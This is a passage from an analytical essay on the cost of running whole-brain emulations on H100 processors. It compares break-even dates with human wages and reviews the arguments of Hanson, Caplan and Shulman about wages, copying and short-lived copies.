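The purchase price comes to 57 to 80 cents an hour when spread over five years of continuous use. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so electricity adds 14 cents an hour at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The remaining $1.80 to $2 of the $2.74 covers the rest of the server, the network, the building, staff, loans and profit.

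Short-term rental prices also include a scarcity premium. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the cost of building AI data centres, spread over five years, at $8.6 to $11.4 million per megawatt per year. Contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million per megawatt per year, compared with $9.7 to $18.7 million for five-year contracts. An emulation project that committed for five years might therefore pay between a quarter and a half of the short-term price. Short-term prices may also fall soon, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

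### Three cases and their break-even dates

The costs in the table assume a price of $2.74 an hour for every processor. They are compared with $100, roughly what an employer pays for an hour of skilled work. The last two columns show how many years it would take for the cost to reach $100 if it falls tenfold every 5.8 years, like the price of AI computing, or every 9.8 years, like the price of memory bandwidth.

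| Model | Processors | Slowdown factor | Cost per emulated hour | Multiple of $100 | Years, computing trend | Years, bandwidth trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Brain, as run | 14,012 | 65–119 | $2.5–4.6 million | 25,000–46,000 | 26–27 | 43–46 |
| Point neurons, Schons's estimate | 20,000 | 1 | $55,000 | 550 | 16 | 27 |
| Five compartments, processors at full speed | 30,000 | 1 | $82,000 | 820 | 17 | 29 |
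| Five compartments, 1.8% of full speed | 250,000 | 1 | $680,000 | 6,800 | 22 | 38 |
| 10,000 compartments, processors at full speed | 15 million | 1 | $41 million | 410,000 | 33 | 55 |

At its slowest, Fudan University's Digital Brain took 1.67 million processor-hours per simulated hour. Pricing those processor-hours at the H100 rate would overstate the cost, because the processors were older and had only 16 gigabytes of memory each. About 2,800 H100s could hold the same model. If they ran it at the same speed, a simulated hour would cost $500,000 to $900,000.

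The second case is hypothetical, and Schons expects such a model to run slower than real time. If it ran ten times slower, an emulated hour would cost $550,000. If his 20,000 processors were H100s, they would also have too little memory for synapses that learn. Storing 10^14 such synapses takes 2.4 petabytes, which requires 30,000 H100s.

Memory also determines the number of processors in the cheaper five-compartment case. The arithmetic alone would need about 4,500 H100s at their full 32-bit speed. If the processors reached only 1.8 percent of that speed, as the Fugaku supercomputer did when it simulated the mouse cortex, arithmetic would determine the number instead and the cost would rise eightfold. The last row uses the roadmap's 10,000 compartments per neuron, at 10^21 FLOP/s.

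Under the computing trend, a five-year contract would bring these dates forward by about two to three and a half years. But both trends may be too optimistic for the models limited by memory, since memory prices are back at their 2008 level. The 2.4 petabytes of ordinary memory needed for a real-time emulation would cost $62 million, or $1,400 an hour over five years, which is 14 times the target even before paying for processors and electricity.

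Running the emulation faster would lower the memory cost per emulated hour, because the same memory would serve more hours. At ten times real time, that cost would be $140. Electricity is less of an obstacle. At the best efficiency measured on the cortical microcircuit, emulating a human brain would take 1.3 megawatts, which costs $130 an hour, and efficiency has been improving steadily.

A person who works 1,800 hours a year lives through 8,760 hours. An emulation that kept the same schedule, including sleep and time off, would therefore cost nearly five times as much per hour of work as per hour of experience.

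AI agents are far cheaper than emulations or people. Leading language models have typically cost $10 to $30 per million tokens written, so an hour of continuous writing at 100 tokens a second costs $4 to $11. Agents also read a great deal, which can multiply that cost several times. Even if an agent costs $50 an hour, one emulated hour in the second case would cost as much as 1,100 hours of agent work.

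### What copies can share

AI agents are cheap partly because they share memory. A language model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fits on 16 H100s, which together rent for $44 an hour. The parameters don't change while people use the model, so the processors can read each one from memory once and apply it to many users' requests. If 50 people use the model at once, each person's share is 88 cents an hour. Each user needs separate memory only for the text of their own session and the model's intermediate results.

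Two copies of an emulation are also identical at first and could share all their data. Once they receive different input, their neurons fire at different times, so each copy needs its own voltages and record of spikes in transit. Together these take about 35 terabytes, or 1.5 percent of the memory the synapses need. The wiring could stay shared for much longer, because new connections form slowly.

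Synaptic strengths are the difficult part. As with snapshots, storing only the strengths that have changed saves memory until about 40 percent of them have changed. If each synapse received an average of one spike a second and every spike changed its strength, the copies would reach that point after half a second.

If lasting changes are rarer, sharing could continue for weeks. At one percent of synapses a day, the copies would reach the 40 percent mark after about 50 days. The actual rate depends on the brain's unknown learning rules.

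Even copies that never learned would share fewer memory reads than copies of a language model do. At a mean firing rate of 1 Hz, only one neuron in 10,000 fires in each 0.1-millisecond step, so two copies would rarely need the same synapses at the same moment, and the processors would have to fetch them separately for each copy. The 30,000 H100s have enough peak bandwidth for about five copies with fixed synapses, which would cut the cost per copy from $82,000 to about $16,000 an hour. Those copies could not form new memories, so they would be useful only for very short tasks.

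### Hanson's argument that wages fall to the cost of hardware

Robin Hanson gave the first detailed account of what cheap copying would do to an economy. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, takes the example of an emulated contract lawyer and argues in four steps:

- Emulations arrive while human-level AI is still too hard to build, so human minds remain valuable.
- A copy of a trained lawyer can start work immediately, without a childhood or law school.
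- Some emulated lawyers will agree to a new copy whenever its wages would give it a life worth living. The copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.
- Those lawyers keep copying themselves until wages fall to the lowest that any of them will accept.

Wages would fall even if only a few emulations thought this way, because their copies would soon fill the market. The population would then grow as fast as factories could make the hardware and lenders would finance it.

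Hanson later expressed the result as a formula in an interview with Gizmodo. The wage for a job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training for that job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to attract a second competitor. The cost of a scan can be divided among copies in the same way. Schons's figure of $100 billion for the first human connectome would add $2 million an hour to the cost of a single emulation that worked 50,000 hours, or $2 an hour if a million copies each worked that long.

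At 2026 prices none of this would happen, because nobody would lend $82,000 for an hour of work worth $100. Hanson's economy could not begin before the break-even date. After that, wages would fall with the price of hardware, by about a third each year if the computing trend continued. The limited supply of hardware would also keep the population of emulations small at first. A one-gigawatt data centre can power about 700,000 H100s, enough to run 24 emulations at 30,000 H100s each.

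Hanson's first premise is now the weakest, because AI systems already do much of the skilled work that emulations were supposed to take over. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes machines that at first raise human wages by making people more productive, and later lower them by replacing people. Machines could replace emulated workers in the same way. If an AI agent can do a job for $10 an hour, an emulation has to cost no more than that to compete, which would take another 5.8 years if computing costs keep falling on trend. Language-model algorithms also become roughly three times as efficient each year, on top of the gains from cheaper chips, so emulations would fall further behind unless their software improved as quickly.

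### Objections from economists

In an Econlib review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan accepts its argument about wages. He writes that the Malthusian model, in which population grows until incomes reach subsistence, has failed for biological humans for centuries but would apply to minds that can be copied like software.

Caplan rejects most of Hanson's other claims in a longer critique for Econlib (2016). Hanson expects the economy to double every month or so, partly because he thinks factories could copy themselves within weeks. His evidence includes a 3D printer that can make half of its own parts in three days. Caplan replies that hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent such growth, including zoning laws, scarce natural resources and any crucial task that emulations do badly. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. The memory shortage of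 2026 is a small example of such a bottleneck.

Caplan also doubts that emulations would behave like ordinary people. Employers would copy very few people, and he expects them to choose humble workaholics who don't complain. This would weaken Hanson's predictions about how emulations live but strengthen his prediction about wages, because such people would agree to be copied on worse terms.

Another of his objections depends on how fast emulations run. He calculates that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance per calendar year would be about 40 percent. This assumes around a hundred generations a year, which would require emulations to run thousands of times faster than real time. The fastest simulation of even a small patch of cortex has run 22.7 times faster than real time.

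*Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?* argues that emulations might quickly gain vast new resources, for instance by surrounding the sun with solar collectors, and that ordinary economics would then be a poor guide. Such resources would raise the limit on population but not necessarily wages, because cheaper hardware would also make copies cheaper to create.

### Shulman's short-lived copies

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that the winners in this same market would be superorganisms, his term for groups of copies whose members are willing to be deleted for the sake of the group.

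Shulman's first premise is that people's productivity varies greatly with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A group could save an emulation in its best state, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. It would also avoid the fivefold increase in computing due to sleep and leisure.

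Restarting an emulation wastes processor time while its data loads. Loading 2.4 petabytes at 10 terabytes per second takes four minutes, which costs $5,500 at $82,000 an hour. Restoring only the synaptic strengths takes 40 seconds and costs about $900. Hourly restarts would therefore add between 1 and 7 percent to the cost, but restarting for a one-minute task would make little sense.

Shulman also identifies better training and reliable loyalty as sources of advantage. A group could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and keep only the best. It could also test a saved copy's loyalties exhaustively, then delete each working copy before its values could drift. When wages barely cover hardware, even a modest advantage would let such a group outbid everyone else for processors. A group with shared values could also limit its own copying to keep its prices up, without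 relying on courts to punish piracy.

The argument works only if some people would accept deletion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives being destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere. He acknowledges that this is a different question from whether a copy would agree to be deleted because its siblings live on.

Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that property rights and contracts can produce most of these gains more cheaply. For example, a copy could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. He also thinks that constantly returning to one saved version would slow innovation, because copies in different jobs learn different things and there may be no way to merge that knowledge into a single mind. When a reader of Caplan's critique suggested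 switching an emulated chef on for one recipe and then off again, Hanson answered that in many jobs workers become more useful as they get to know their customers, tools and suppliers.

Both could be right about different jobs. Shulman's method suits work that can be done without remembering the previous week, which is also the work that AI agents already do most cheaply.

### Running an emulation at a loss

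An emulation that can't compete on price has to offer something only a copy of a brain can provide. Schons became interested in emulation as a way to make AI share human values. He is now less certain of that approach, given how fast AI is developing, and puts more weight on emulation's use in science. Researchers could try some experiments on an emulation before a living brain, for example in mental health research.

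Cost per hour matters less for experiments, because many are short. At $82,000 an hour, a ten-second trial costs $230 and a five-minute session $6,900. But testing a drug requires a model that includes the receptors the drug acts on, and the cheapest models leave those out. Animal models are already affordable. Schons estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest neurons would need 20 processors, which comes to $55 an hour.

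An emulation could also generate data to train a smaller, cheaper network to behave like the original person. A few seconds of behaviour might be fairly easy to imitate, but learning how the person's beliefs and memories change over a year would probably require running the emulation for a year, which would cost $720 million.

People who wanted to go on living as emulations would pay the same amount each year. Running at a tenth of normal speed wouldn't reduce it, because the model would still fill the same 30,000 processors, and they would get only about five weeks of experience a year.
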